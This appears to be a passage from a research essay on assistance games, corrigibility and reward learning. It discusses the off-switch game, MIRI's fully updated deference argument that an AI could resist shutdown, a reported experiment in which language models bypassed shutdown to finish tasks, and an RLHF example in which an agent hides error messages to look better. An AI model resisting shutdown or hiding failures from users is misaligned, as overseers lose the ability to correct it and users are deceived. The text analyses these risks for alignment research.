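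Her decisions must also depend on the action's value. If she pressed the switch on the toss of a coin, waiting would be worth −0.2. For a robot whose belief about the value is a normal distribution with mean μ and variance σ², the incentive to wait is

Δ = σ² · E[π′] − |μ| · Pr(C)

Here π′ is how steeply the human's probability of allowing the action rises with its value, and C is the event that she overrules the robot's best guess. Greater uncertainty strengthens the incentive only to the extent that her choices reflect the action's value. A robot that underestimates how much it knows produces less value for her, so designers can't simply make it as unsure as possible.

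### What moves and what stays the same

In this model, interaction changes the robot's belief about θ but not its goal. After seeing the two staples, the robot acts differently, but its goal is still a high total reward under the human's actual θ. If she had made two paperclips, the robot would have made 90 paperclips in pursuit of the same goal. Her action gives the robot evidence that narrows the candidates for θ, but it doesn't help determine what the robot's goal is, because the designer stipulated that goal before she acted.

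Hadfield-Menell and colleagues close their paper on the assistance game by recommending machines that "provably converge to the right purpose as they go along". In the model, only the robot's estimate of the human's reward converges, although the wording suggests that the purpose itself changes. *A Game-Theoretic Analysis of the Off-Switch Game* (2017) explicitly separates the robot's objective from its uncertainty. The objective is to maximize the human's utility function, and the robot is uncertain which utility function chance has given her.

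A robot with a hostile goal could use the same belief update, since the formula doesn't include the robot's own payoff. A robot built to minimize the human's reward could watch her make two staples, reach the same estimate of 1/6, and make 90 paperclips. Once she discovered this, she would stop teaching it, and the robot would need a different model of her behavior, but it could still use Bayes' rule.

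One objection is that defining the robot's goal as "the human's reward" barely constrains what it pursues. The robot can learn her actual wishes only through its prior and its model of how she behaves, so in practice these determine its goal. *Should Robots be Obedient?* (2017) proves that one kind of robot will disobey even its first order if none of its candidate θs would make that order optimal. Carey (2017), in *Incorrigibility in the CIRL Framework*, gives scenarios in which a programmer's error in the reward function removes the robot's incentive to follow shutdown commands. If the programmer in the off-switch example enters the bad outcome as +2 instead of −10, the robot is certain that the action is good. When the human reaches for the switch, it can only conclude that she is making a mistake.

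Two robots instructed to maximize the same person's reward could watch her for a year and still pursue different things, because they began with different priors or different models of her. We could say that they share a goal and at least one of them is wrong about her, or that each robot's goal is to maximize whatever reward function its prior and model would eventually select. The first description fits what the designers intended, but the second fits the robots better when the true reward function is not among the candidates they consider, because no evidence can then lead them to it. Some reward functions also predict identical behavior, so a robot's choice between them depends only on its prior.

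The objection does show that the designer stipulates the prior and the model of the human as well as the stated goal. But the designer chooses all three before the first exchange, so even on the second description, the interaction supplies only the evidence to which they are applied.

Complete certainty is a harder case. If the robot's belief settles entirely on one θ, nothing the human does later can change it. From then on, the robot behaves in every situation like one built with that θ as its own goal. If only behavior counts toward content, no fact makes its goal the human's reward rather than, say, staples, and the interaction has changed what the goal is about. Someone who also counts internal structure, as Lewis did, can still distinguish the robot's goal from its belief because the robot stores them separately. When the model allows for some randomness in the human's behavior, the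 belief can approach certainty without reaching it, and strong enough evidence can still change it.

### Fully updated deference

The off-switch result assumes that the human's decision is the robot's only source of information about the action. Hadfield-Menell and colleagues acknowledge that a robot with other sources might disable the switch, learn what it needs from those sources, and then decide. The Machine Intelligence Research Institute (MIRI), Eliezer Yudkowsky's organization, developed a broader objection called the problem of fully updated deference. Astral Codex Ten's *CHAI, Assistance Games, And Fully-Updated Deference* (2022) explains it and reports an exchange between Yudkowsky and Stuart Russell, who co-wrote both 2016 papers and founded the Center for Human-Compatible AI at Berkeley.

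In MIRI's terms, the AI has a meta-utility function, a rule that picks out the correct utility function from facts about people. Suppose the AI thinks people want blue paperclips, red paperclips or yellow staples, each with equal probability. It starts making blue paperclips, sees a programmer run for the off switch, and concludes that blue was wrong. If the right product is worth 1 and a wrong one 0, guessing between the other two has an expected value of 0.5. If people left to themselves would achieve 0.6 by the AI's standard, allowing the shutdown looks better to the AI than guessing.

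But the AI could instead prevent the shutdown, find out which product people want, and make it, which is worth nearly 1. Once the AI has learned all it can from people, it is "fully updated" and has no further reason to defer to them. It can foresee this, so it has a reason to resist being shut down now. This would do no harm if people wanted red paperclips or yellow staples, but MIRI is concerned that what they want may not be among the AI's candidates.

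Russell replied that the example builds in a bad prior that gives every reasonable human preference zero probability. He argued that if the prior excluded the true utility function but allowed one that was 0.1 percent different, people would still get at least 99.9 percent of the utility available to them, probably far more than they would achieve unaided. This holds if the difference measures how much utility people lose. But a function that agrees with theirs in 99.9 percent of situations could still be disastrous if the AI steers toward the remaining 0.1 percent.

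Russell also argued that continuing to observe is itself an action, so the AI would propose it and let people refuse unless it was certain they would agree. An AI that used scarce resources or blocked a railway line while observing couldn't be certain of that.

Yudkowsky answered that the AI will stop learning, even if it is still uncertain, when it expects more evidence to be worth less than the resources needed to gather it. It will then act on the average of the utility functions that remain. He expects that average to be far from human values under any learning rule anyone can currently write. A perfect rule would produce an AI that does what people want, but even that AI wouldn't let them edit the rule. If its programmers had left out a line of code, it would stop them from adding it.

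According to Astral Codex Ten, the two sides disagree about whether the AI could end up with a wrong model of human utility that can't be corrected. They also want different things from corrigibility, a machine's willingness to accept correction and shutdown. Researchers who find MIRI's argument convincing mostly expect that the prior will be wrong or that the available data won't be enough to identify human values. They want corrigibility to protect people when value learning fails. Uncertainty about reward can't provide that protection in the limit of unlimited evidence, because the AI's behavior then depends on the learning rule these researchers distrust. The argument is less worrying to people who think this limit is far away or who expect researchers to keep improving the rule as AI advances.

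Neither Russell nor Yudkowsky suggests that talking to people would change the AI's underlying goal. MIRI's objection depends on that goal staying the same. MIRI argues that the AI would accept every fact people give it about their wishes, and resist only when they try to change the rule that turns those facts into a target.

### Two results from 2026

Most work on assistance games describes what ideal players would do, without showing how players could learn to do it. *Provably Optimal Learning Algorithms for Assistance Games* (Ananthakrishnan, Bedaywi and colleagues, 2026) gives learning methods with guarantees. In each round, the human sees her current preference and acts, the assistant sees her action and responds, and both receive the same reward. The methods are judged against the best fixed pair of strategies chosen with hindsight.

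Their methods guarantee a fraction 1 − 1/e of this benchmark, about 63 percent, minus a total shortfall that grows at most like T^(3/4), up to logarithmic factors. The bound on the average shortfall per round therefore shrinks as play continues, and halving it takes about sixteen times as many rounds. If the players agree beforehand on a code that links sequences of human actions to assistant strategies, the total shortfall grows only like T^(1/2), and halving the average bound takes about four times as many rounds. No efficient method can guarantee a fraction better than 63 percent unless the complexity classes RP and NP are equal.

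These guarantees depend on three assumptions that a real email assistant wouldn't satisfy:

- The human follows a learning algorithm of her own.
- The assistant sees the exact reward after every round.
- The sequence of preferences is settled before play, so preferences may change over time but not in response to what the players do.

Without the last assumption, the guarantee can fail. In one of their games, the human has only two signals with which to convey three possible preferences. An opponent who chooses each preference after studying the players' past behavior can hold them to a success rate of ½, when some fixed code, chosen in hindsight, would have achieved at least ⅔. The players therefore fall short of that code by at least a sixth of a point per round, however long they play. This is a worst case, but the theorem also doesn't cover a user who changes her mind after seeing the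 assistant's work, even though she isn't trying to defeat it.

Ananthakrishnan and colleagues note that their first method requires the assistant to know only its available actions and the reward it observes. The assistant needs no concept of a human or her preferences. The observed number is her reward by the model's definition. If a developer supplied her approval ratings instead, the same learner would pursue those.

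In *Corrigible Assistance in One Round*, Lazarski and Fisac (2026) study how a robot can learn a human's goal from one action. In their example, a human and a robot each add one block to finish a structure. The human's goal is either to have both blocks at the side or to have one at the side and one on top. Suppose the robot gives the first goal a probability of 0.25, but the human wants it and places her block at the side.

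A robot that interprets this literally assumes she chose as though working alone. Someone working alone would always make this placement under the first goal and would make it half the time under the second, so the robot's belief in the first goal rises from 0.25 to only 0.4. It still considers the second goal more likely and wrongly puts its own block on top. Placing her block on top instead wouldn't have helped, because that would be evidence for the second goal. Whenever the starting probability of the first goal is below ⅓, she has no move that stops this robot from building the wrong structure.

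The robot can do better by assuming that she chose her move with its response in mind. If she wanted the second goal, she would have placed her block on top, because even a robot that took her move literally would then be very likely to put the other block at the side. Since she placed it at the side, the robot can infer that she wants the first goal. In the limit of a perfectly rational human, this one move raises the robot's belief in the first goal to 1 from any positive starting probability.

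Lazarski and Fisac prove that this reasoning gives the best possible play when every goal has its own distinguishing actions and the human loses nothing by using them. The proof also assumes that both players know the robot's prior and are fully rational. They call the robot corrigible because the human can steer it to any goal on its list. MIRI's concern was about goals that aren't on the list, so the theorem doesn't address it. The example does show how much depends on the robot's model of the human. The same placement leaves one robot at 0.4 and takes the other to 1, though both have the goal of maximizing her reward.

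### Whether people have a reward function

The assistance game lets the robot be uncertain about which reward function a person has, but assumes that she has one. Spizzirri (2026) objects to this assumption in *The Specification Trap*, drawing on the philosopher Isaiah Berlin's view that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. A utility function ranks all outcomes by giving each one a number. If Berlin was right, the true function that the robot tries to estimate doesn't exist.

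The robot will still produce an estimate, and this can weaken its deference. Suppose the email assistant asks its user whether it may read her friends' private messages to catch urgent ones. She can't rank convenience against their privacy, but she has to answer, so she says yes on Monday and no on Thursday. *Why AI Safety Requires Uncertainty, Incomplete Preferences, and Non-Archimedean Utilities* (Benavoli, Facchini and Zaffalon, 2025) proves that a person forced to choose between options she finds incomparable will look irrational to the machine. In the off-switch game, a human who seems to make mistakes gives the robot less reason to wait for her, so the assistant would trust its user less because she couldn't rank the two.

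Benavoli and colleagues conclude that the model must drop the assumption that people can compare every pair of options. For example, the machine could represent a person with several utility functions and rank one option above another only when all the functions agree. Spizzirri replies that the machine still has to act when the functions disagree. It must weigh the values against each other, choose arbitrarily, or ask the person every time, which he thinks won't scale.

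It seems reasonable for the machine to ask her about the private messages, provided it treats her answer as a decision, as with the receipts she had never thought about. Her answer makes the content of her request more definite but does not replace the machine's goal, which was to serve her wishes whatever they turned out to be.

### Networks in which nobody wrote the goal

These results all concern a machine that already has the right kind of goal. *Corrigibility Transformation* (2025) points out that the off-switch result requires an agent already trying to optimize a human's utility function, and calls this "a difficult open problem". *The Veto Variable* (2026) adds that the agent's uncertainty must be well calibrated, another property that a designer can specify in a model but has to produce somehow in a real system.

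Developers train language models by gradient descent, which adjusts the weights in many small steps so that the outputs score better. Nobody writes "maximize the human's reward" into the network or gives it a prior over θ. Russell said in the 2022 exchange that this difficulty applies only to AI based on deep learning, and that future systems might combine deep learning with more programmable methods. REVOIR already does this on a small scale by building the shared reward into the software around its language model, but the goal is not written into the model itself.

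Benavoli and colleagues describe an experiment in which Schlatter and colleagues gave language models a series of tasks and warned them that starting the next one would trigger a shutdown. Several models, including GPT-5, Grok 4 and Gemini 2.5 Pro, sometimes bypassed the shutdown to finish their work. Most models resisted more often when the instruction to allow shutdown was in the system prompt, which is supposed to take priority, than when it was in the user's message. If an assistance-game robot resisted shutdown, its designer could check whether it was too confident about the value of the task or underestimated human judgment. A language model might have either fault, or it might never have had the human's reward as its goal, but its developers have no written goal to check.

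## What no series of questions can separate

Suppose the email assistant does have the goal its designer intended, to maximize its user's reward, and the user answers its questions for years. It still might not learn her reward function, because some differences between reward functions never show up in some kinds of evidence.

Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues (2023), in *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, worked out which differences between reward functions a given data source can never reveal. They treat a data source as a function that takes a person's reward function and returns all the data it would ever produce, such as every choice she would make between two outcomes. Reward functions that produce the same data belong to the same class, and no amount of that data can separate them. When a class contains more than one reward function,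 each is *partially identifiable* from that data source, which is a precise form of underdetermination.

The ambiguity doesn't matter when an assistant only has to choose the best acts, because any reward function with the same best acts as hers will do. Skalse and colleagues call this *ambiguity tolerance*. A use of the learned function tolerates the ambiguity if every reward function in the class gives the same result.

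### Potential shaping

One well-known ambiguity comes from *potential shaping*, which moves reward from one step to another without changing which plan is best. It gives each state s a number Φ(s), called its potential, with 0 for states where the task is over. It then changes the reward for going from s to s′ by action a:

R′(s, a, s′) = R(s, a, s′) + γΦ(s′) − Φ(s)

The discount rate γ determines how much a reward counts if it comes one step later. Suppose γ is 0.9, and the assistant can either delete the newsletters at once or sort the inbox first and then delete them. Suppose also that the sorted inbox has a potential of 10 and every other state has a potential of 0.

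| Step | Original reward | Shaped reward |
|---|---|---|
| Delete at once | 5 | 5 |
| Sort | 0 | 0 + 0.9 × 10 − 0 = 9 |
| Delete after sorting | 10 | 10 + 0 − 10 = 0 |

Under the original rewards, sorting and then deleting is worth 0 + 0.9 × 10 = 9. Under the shaped rewards, it is worth 9 + 0.9 × 0 = 9. Deleting at once is worth 5 under both. The original function seems to reward a well-cleared inbox and the shaped one seems to reward sorting, yet both score sorting first 4 points higher than deleting at once. It is doubtful that they express two different goals. They may just spread credit for one goal in different ways.

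The two functions can still recommend different acts. If the assistant keeps the same numbers but γ drops to 0.4, sorting first is worth only 4 under the original function, so deleting at once is better. Under the shaped function, sorting first is still worth 9. More generally, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that if a learner can't detect potential shaping from its data, almost any change in the discount rate can leave it with a function that recommends the wrong acts.

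A change in the environment (the rules that link acts to outcomes) exposes a different ambiguity. Suppose the mail software loses one archived letter in ten, and archiving a letter is worth 1 to the user on average. Her reward might be 2 for a letter safely archived and −8 for a lost one, since 0.9 × 2 − 0.1 × 8 = 1. It might also be 0 for a safe letter and 10 for a lost one. Someone who only watches her archive letters will never learn which reward function she has, and the difference doesn't matter with this software. But if an update makes the software lose half of all archived letters, archiving is worth −3 under the first reward function and 5 under the second.

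Even a tiny change in the software can matter, because some candidates are extreme. A function that gives 101 for a safe letter and −899 for a lost one also averages 1 when 10 percent of letters are lost, but its average falls to −9 if the loss rate rises to 11 percent. Skalse and Abate measure the distance between reward functions on a scale from 0 to 1. They prove that if the environment's rules differ at all, even in one state, some candidates can be at the maximum distance from each other. In the environment where the learning took place, the same candidates rank every policy the same way, provided the learner had the right model of how the person chooses. The result about changed rules assumes that rewards can depend on an act's outcome as well as the act itself, which seems right for lost mail.

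### Watching, comparing and asking

Asking her whether she would rather have a letter safe or lost settles the archiving case at once, so questions can be more informative than watching her. Skalse and colleagues worked out what each kind of evidence leaves undetermined, assuming unlimited data in one environment.

| Evidence | What it cannot separate |
|---|---|
| All the best acts in every situation | Reward functions with the same best acts |
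| Acts by someone who errs more often when less is at stake | Functions related by potential shaping, or by shifting reward between chance outcomes while keeping the average |
| Comparisons of short stretches of behavior, with the same pattern of errors | Functions that differ only on steps that can't happen |
| Comparisons of whole episodes, with the same pattern of errors | Functions that differ on steps that never come up, or by potential shaping that gives every starting state the same potential |
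| Choices between gambles over whole episodes | The same, plus functions that differ only in scale |

In the standard model, a person's error rate reveals how strongly she prefers one outcome to another. She picks the outcome she values more 73 percent of the time when the gap is 1 point, and 95 percent of the time when it is 3 points. If she never erred, comparisons might reveal only the order of her preferences. Rewards of 0, 1 and 10 put three outcomes in the same order as rewards of 0, 9 and 10, but an even chance of the best or the worst outcome beats getting the middle one for certain only under the first set. Inferring the strength of her preferences this way depends heavily on her errors having exactly the assumed pattern, and real people's errors don't.

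A learner can find out even more about an agent's goals if it chooses the situations the agent faces. *Towards Resolving Unidentifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (Amin and Singh, 2016) describes an agent in a grid that always takes the shortest path to square x. It may care only about x, or it may also like square y a little. No number of walks through the same grid will show which. By moving the walls, an experimenter could find that the agent goes to y instead when x is at least 11 steps away and y is at most 4 steps away.

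Amin and Singh prove that an experimenter with complete control over the environment needs very few experiments. The experimenter first offers the agent choices between pairs of states to find the best and worst ones, then offers each remaining state against a gamble between those two, adjusting the odds until the agent is indifferent. If the agent is indifferent when the gamble has a 30 percent chance of the worst state, the state is worth 0.7 on a scale from 0 for the worst to 1 for the best. The number of experiments grows only with the logarithm of the number of states divided by the permitted error. The zero point and the units remain ambiguous, but this is harmless, like the choice between dollars and cents. The method works only if the agent cares about something, because an agent that is indifferent to everything could behave in any way.

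They also tested a weaker experimenter, who could only add or remove walls in a 10-by-10 maze. One square was worth 10, five were worth 1, and the rest were worth nothing. After 25 mazes that the learner chose for itself, its largest error on any square averaged 0.27. With randomly drawn mazes, the best result was 0.97, nearly the full difference between a square worth 1 and one worth nothing. With a single maze, the error was above 5. *Repeated Inverse Reinforcement Learning* (2017) points out that the original assistance game stays in a single environment, so the human's teaching doesn't remove the ambiguity.

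An email assistant can't change its user's circumstances to see how she responds, as an experimenter can by rearranging a maze. It can ask what she would do if her archive were unreliable or her landlord changed his address, but it then learns only what she says she would do.

### Preferences and rationality

All these results assume that the learner knows how a person's choices follow from her reward function. *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents* (Armstrong and Mindermann, 2017) drops that assumption. It describes a person by a reward function R and a planner p, which turns her rewards into behavior and includes all her biases. An observer sees only the resulting policy, p(R), and has to infer both R and p from it.

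Any reward function can fit a user's behavior if we assume nothing about her planner, the process that turns her rewards into actions. For example, a user who always keeps her landlord's letters may want to keep them and be choosing sensibly. She may instead want to get rid of them but always choose the act that is worst by her own standards, or she may want nothing and keep letters regardless. A fourth account gives her a reward of 1 for doing exactly what she does in each situation and 0 for anything else, which makes her perfectly rational whatever she does. Putting her in more situations doesn't rule out any of these accounts, because each can fit her behavior in all of them.

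Armstrong and Mindermann show that the absurd accounts are among the simplest, so being needlessly complicated is not a reason to reject them. They measure an account's complexity by the length of the shortest program that describes it. Any account of a person has to contain enough information to produce her behavior. Once a program can do that, a few more lines turn it into "she wants whatever she does". A realistic account has to add details about her biases, such as why irrelevant numbers sway the price she will pay for chocolate more than for wine. Turning a sensible account into its opposite takes only two minus signs, one on the reward and one on the planner. The argument assumes a reasonable programming language, since someone could design one in which the true account was the shortest. Armstrong and Mindermann argue that realistic accounts are longer, but this is a conjecture they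 have not proved.

Nobody seriously believes that the user wants to lose her landlord's letters, but the same problem arises in ordinary life. If she says she wants to stop reading work mail at night but reads it every night, she may be too weak-willed to stop, or she may not really want to. People often agree in such cases, and Armstrong and Mindermann conclude that people must share assumptions about what humans tend to want and what counts as roughly rational. They call these *normative assumptions* and argue that observation alone can't supply them. A learner therefore needs some of these assumptions before it can learn what the user wants from her answers.

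### When the user sees only part of what happened

A person's answers can also mislead because she doesn't know what the system did. *When Your AIs Deceive You* (Lang, Foote and colleagues, 2024) studies reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which developers train a model using people's comparisons of its outputs. In one example, an agent installs a graphics driver, which is worth 1 point, and can then try to install CUDA, a package that runs calculations on graphics cards. Success adds 10 points and failure subtracts 5. The agent can also add a command that hides error messages, but a hidden failure subtracts an extra point because the user would rather know about it.

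She sees only the log. If CUDA installs, the log shows it whether or not the agent hides errors. If CUDA fails and the agent hides the error, the log shows only the driver, just as it would if the agent had stopped after installing the driver. Suppose she thinks these two explanations are equally likely. Stopping is worth 1 and a hidden failure is worth 1 − 6 = −5, so on average she values this log at −2. A visible failure is worth 1 − 5 = −4. Hiding a failure therefore raises her estimate from −4 to −2, while the actual value falls from −4 to −5.

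If the installation has an even chance of success, the three plans compare as follows.

| Plan | True value | How it looks to her |
|---|---|---|
| Stop after the driver | 1 | −2 |
| Try CUDA, showing errors | 3.5 | 3.5 |
| Try CUDA, hiding errors | 3 | 4.5 |

Training on her comparisons favors hiding errors. She could prevent this by being suspicious enough to think a bare log meant a hidden failure more than five times in six, because showing errors would then look better to her. But if the installation had only a 10 percent chance of success, the agent should stop after the driver, and a very suspicious user would rate that log so low that training would favor an attempt that showed its errors but would probably fail.

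Telling the learner what she can see and what she believes fixes some cases but not this one, because a successful installation produces the same log whether or not the agent was set to hide errors. The learner can infer from her comparisons only the average value of those two successes, weighted by how likely she thinks each is. If she thinks them equally likely, a reward function that adds 100 to a success with errors hidden and subtracts 100 from an ordinary success fits every comparison she could make. A learner that settled on that function would hide errors every time. In Lang and colleagues' test with these numbers, the agent hid errors even when its learner had a correct model of what she could see.

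They contrast this with potential shaping, which in their setting only adds the same constant to the value of every episode. The ambiguity about hidden errors concerns something the user cares about, and her answers don't contain the information because she never had it.

### The approval problem

The installation example is a special case of a more general difficulty. Doing what the user wants and doing what she would say when asked are different goals, but her answers may not be able to separate them. The argument has four premises:

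1. The only evidence about which goal is the right one consists of what she says when asked.
2. Whatever she says when asked is what she would say when asked, so every answer fits "do what she would say".
3. Every answer also fits "do what she wants", because she either reported her wish correctly or slipped in some ordinary way, such as forgetting, guessing or being polite.
4. Evidence that fits two candidates equally well cannot separate them.

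It follows that no series of answers separates "do what she wants" from "do what she would say".

The third premise is the weakest, because slips can't explain everything. If half her answers had to be slips, it would be better to revise the account of what she wants. But fixing this premise makes the problem worse, because the rule that reproduces her mistakes then fits better than the one that tracks her wishes. Suppose she answers 100 questions, and five times she says "delete" about a letter she would want to keep, because she doesn't recognize her landlord's new company name. The rule that tracks her wishes matches only 95 of her answers, while the rule that reproduces her mistakes matches all 100. Her answers can never count against "do what she would say", though they can count against "do what she wants". Lang and colleagues have a similar result, that with enough comparisons, ordinary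 training recovers how good the agent's work looks to her.

Both goals are consistent with the user wanting the landlord's letter kept and saying "delete" when asked. They differ over which of these facts the assistant should act on, and no further fact about her settles that. In an assistance game, the designer settles it before the first question. The argument matters most when nobody has written the goal down and a system gets it from training on people's answers, as when models come to pursue approval.

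Her later regrets can't separate the goal of doing what she wants from every goal of doing what she says. Suppose she approves the deletion of an old folder in March, then complains in June when she discovers that it held her tenancy agreement. Her complaint is evidence that what she said in March wasn't what she wanted, and it counts against the goal of following her first answer. But the complaint is also something she says, so the goal "do what she would say by the end of June" fits both the approval and the complaint. Each new regret rules out one such goal but leaves another with a later date.

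That is still progress, since a goal based on what she will say in June protects her tenancy agreement. If the date is late enough, and she knows everything relevant by then, the rival goal may hardly differ from doing what she wants. But the two still differ over losses she never discovers, such as a missing letter from an old friend. An assistant that follows what she will say also gains from keeping her ignorant.

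Her behavior is better evidence, because the first premise doesn't hold for it. Suppose she tells the assistant that a gardening newsletter is unimportant but opens it every Sunday. Her reading is a reason to keep the newsletter, despite what she said. Skalse and colleagues prove that combining two data sources reduces the ambiguity whenever each can separate some reward functions that the other can't. They add that most sources leave similar ambiguities in a fixed environment, but what people say and what they do leave different ones here.

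Using her conduct as evidence of her wishes requires an assumption about how the two are related, and Armstrong and Mindermann showed that conduct can't supply that assumption. She may love the newsletter, or she may open it from habit and wish it would stop coming. If we make the ordinary assumption that people mostly do what they want when they know what they are doing, her conduct is evidence of what she wants, and a year of it could be strong evidence. The approval argument therefore holds when a system has only her answers, but not when it can use everything it could learn about her. The argument still applies to cases in which she neither acts nor finds out, and some philosophers would add that in those cases it may be unclear whether she has a definite wish at all.

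### The assistant's uncertainty and the observer's

These theorems might be applied to two different questions. An assistant tries to infer its user's reward function from what she says and does, and an auditor tries to infer the assistant's goal from what the assistant does.

The mathematics also applies when the observed agent is the assistant instead of a person. Skalse and Abate's theorems hold if the assistant's behavior follows from a reward function, if it does so in one of the ways they model, and if the auditor sees only behavior. A language model may not meet the first two conditions. Armstrong and Mindermann's result requires much weaker assumptions because it allows any planner, and it applies to any system whose behavior an observer tries to explain by a goal and a degree of competence.

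The auditor has advantages that the assistant lacks. The auditor can run a copy of the assistant on invented inboxes, which comes close to the control that Amin and Singh assumed. One inbox might contain a letter that the user would want to keep but would, through a misunderstanding, tell the assistant to delete. If the assistant has the facts and acts competently, its choice distinguishes the two goals that her answers did not. This works only if the copy can't tell the invented inbox from a real one.

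An auditor can also examine a system's internal workings. In an appendix, Armstrong and Mindermann describe Alice, who holds a strong hand at poker and calls Bob's bet. She may want his money and judge from the cards that she will probably win, or she may want to please him by letting him win and judge from his confidence that he has the better hand. Either would explain the call. If her decision procedure estimates her chance of winning from the cards and calls when it is above one half, she seems to want the money. If it estimates the chance from Bob's manner and calls when it is below one half, she seems to want to please him. But this reading assumes that the part labeled "chance of winning" represents her chance of winning, so the question about her goal becomes a question about what her internal states mean.

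### When the ambiguity does no harm

The strongest reply is that the assistant can act without knowing which candidate is true if every remaining candidate recommends the same act. Most mail meets this condition. On any reading of her wishes, the assistant should keep a bill from the landlord and can remove a shop's third reminder about socks. In the environment where it learned, an assistant with good data may never face a choice on which the candidates disagree.

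The reply can be extended to cases where the candidates do disagree. Lazzati and Metelli (2025), in *Robustness in the Face of Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning*, propose choosing the act whose worst loss across the remaining candidates is smallest. Suppose that on one candidate, deleting the old friend's letter loses the user 10 points, and on another it gains her 1 point by tidying up. Keeping the letter is worth 0 on both. Deleting it could lose her 10 points, while keeping it could only forgo 1, so the assistant should keep it. Most existing methods would pick one of the candidates arbitrarily and act as though it were true. Lazzati and Metelli's method also calculates the worst loss the remaining ambiguity could cause, here 1 point. When that loss is too high for every available act, they say, the learner needs more feedback or has to accept a weaker guarantee.

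This is a good way to handle a letter, but the true reward function has to be among the candidates. MIRI worried about this requirement in assistance games. The guarantee also covers only the environment for which someone has worked out the losses. Acts that were equally good under every candidate may no longer be equally good if the user lets the assistant empty the trash permanently, or if she stops reading its reports while she is on vacation.

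The reply also assumes that the assistant is trying to do well by her. An assistant whose goal is to do what she would say has no reason to protect the letter in case she wants it. If she would say "delete", deleting the letter achieves that assistant's goal, even if she wants the letter.

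## What learning from user feedback changes

In an assistance game, a user's corrections change only what the assistant believes about her. If developers retrain a language model on user feedback, a correction can change the model itself. Whether it changes the model's goal depends partly on how developers convert the correction into a training signal and how broadly the model generalizes from it.

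### From a logged exchange to a lesson

The software first logs the request, what the assistant did, and what the user did next. A person or program then extracts a signal from the log, such as a thumbs-down or a complaint in the next message. Finally, the software stores the lesson as a note, or a developer trains it into the model's weights.

Most of the interpretation happens in the middle step. Suppose the user writes back, "You deleted a warranty receipt. Make the summary shorter next time. And will it rain tomorrow?" *Different Feedback, Different Updates* (Li, Pan and colleagues, 2026) uses a language model to split such a message into parts and compare each part with the original task. A part is a "Fix" if every fully correct response would have to satisfy it, a "Spec" if it only expresses a preference among correct responses, and "Null" if it gives no reliable lesson about the task.

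The question about rain is Null and the shorter summary is a Spec. Her correction about the receipt is harder to classify, because it is a Fix only if the instruction to clear out "unimportant mail" already ruled out deleting the receipt. The model therefore has to interpret the request before it can classify the correction, and if it misread the request, it may also misjudge what to learn from the correction.

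Real feedback is also often less usable than simulated feedback. Li and colleagues counted feedback as fully usable if it was relevant and specific, identified a problem and gave the model something to act on. They found such feedback for 97 percent of the training tasks with simulated users and 50 percent of those with real users. A bare rating contains even less information. If the user gives the inbox job a thumbs-down, the developer can't tell whether the user minded the lost receipt or the long summary.

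### Notes with fixed weights

*Learning on the Job* measures how much an agent can gain from feedback when its weights never change. The agent serves customers of a simulated bank and can search about 700 policy documents. After each conversation, it writes a rule of the form "when this happens, do that", which it can look up later. It attempted 97 tasks four times each.

The model Mistral Large succeeded in 6.4 percent of attempts without notes, 10.3 percent when it learned only whether each attempt had succeeded, and 17.0 percent when it also received the correct sequence of actions after each failure. Corrections raised the success rate of a stronger model, Claude Sonnet 5, from 24.8 to 39.7 percent. The feedback was always accurate, which is rare in practice. The company that ran the study also makes the memory system it tested.

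The notes helped almost only when the agent repeated a task. When it first attempted the later tasks, it had already stored lessons from most of the earlier ones. Yet on first attempts, Mistral solved 5 tasks with notes from verdicts, 9 with notes from corrections, and 6 without notes. These differences are small enough to be due to chance.

Each model could also use the other's notes. Mistral succeeded in 28.9 percent of attempts with Sonnet's notes, and Sonnet in 31.4 percent with Mistral's. This makes sense if the notes record how the bank wants things done. Two agents with different goals could both use a rule about replacing a lost card, so an agent can learn from a note without changing its goal.

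### Training experience into the weights

A developer can also move such notes into the weights. Dong, Ye and colleagues (2026), in *Online Experiential Learning for Language Models*, had models play two simple games without telling them the rules. The model first wrote down what it seemed to have learned. The researchers then used two copies of it, a frozen "teacher" with the notes in its context and a "student" without them. The student wrote a response, and training adjusted its weights to reduce this quantity:

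Loss = average over t of D( student(· | x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) ‖ teacher(· | e, x, y₁…yₜ₋₁) )

Here x is the game so far, e is the notes, and y₁…yₜ₋₁ is what the student has written up to that point. D measures how far the student's probabilities for the next word are from the teacher's, and is 0 when they match. A student with a loss of 0 would act as though it had the notes.

On Sokoban, a puzzle about pushing boxes, a model with 4 billion parameters solved 7.5 percent of the puzzles unaided, 18.2 percent with the notes in its context, and 21.4 percent after training. Training on raw transcripts of its games helped much less, and it then solved only 7.8 percent. On the other game, a smaller model learned more from its own notes than from a larger model's, scoring 31.1 percent with its own and 22.7 percent with the larger model's. At the simulated bank, Mistral did better with the stronger model's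 notes than with its own, although the score with its own notes included attempts made before it had written any.

Unlike a note, this training changes the model's dispositions. But it added only what the notes had contained, rules and tactics for a game, to the weights. The prompt told the model what to aim for both before and after training. So a model's weights can change because it is better informed, and a developer can't conclude from a change in the weights that an interaction altered the goal. The feedback in this study also came from the games, so it contained no flattery and overlooked no mistakes.

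User feedback also raises the question of how widely a lesson applies. The user who asked for a shorter summary might want all summaries shorter, or only those about newsletters, or might have been in a hurry that day. Li and colleagues limit how far each lesson spreads by training two small sets of added weights. One, the Generalist, learns Fixes as default behavior. The other, the Specialist, checks the Generalist's response to determine whether an optional refinement applies and is still missing.

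On a benchmark of learning from simulated feedback, this method raised the average score of Qwen3-8B from 49.2 to 55.9 and that of a 14-billion-parameter Ministral model from 49.8 to 53.2. When the researchers trained both Fixes and Specs as defaults, Ministral scored only 51.1. The Specialist also needed training examples of responses it should leave alone. Without them, Ministral's accuracy on a test of following explicit instructions fell from 69.7 to 57.6 percent. Real users' feedback produced smaller gains, about one percentage point for Ministral on new requests from the same source.

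The user never says how broadly her remark should apply. That depends on the rule for sorting feedback, which the researchers chose.

### A model that trained itself every night

In *Learning through Discernment*, Kongsilp (2026) studied what happens when such learning continues for weeks. A small model, usually with 600 million parameters, attempted 30 tasks a day and trained each night on the attempts that a judge had accepted. Kongsilp ran 127 of these "lives", some for a year. In most, the model shopped in a simulated online store. A score from 0 to 100 measured how well its purchases matched the requests in 50 tasks kept out of training.

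The models started at about 13. The table shows the average scores with three of the judges.

| Basis for accepting an attempt as a lesson | Day 7 | Day 14 |
|---|---|---|
| The true outcome | 62 | 63 |
| The model's own judgment | 55 | 27 |
| The model's own judgment after hearing the user's reaction | 45 | 23 |

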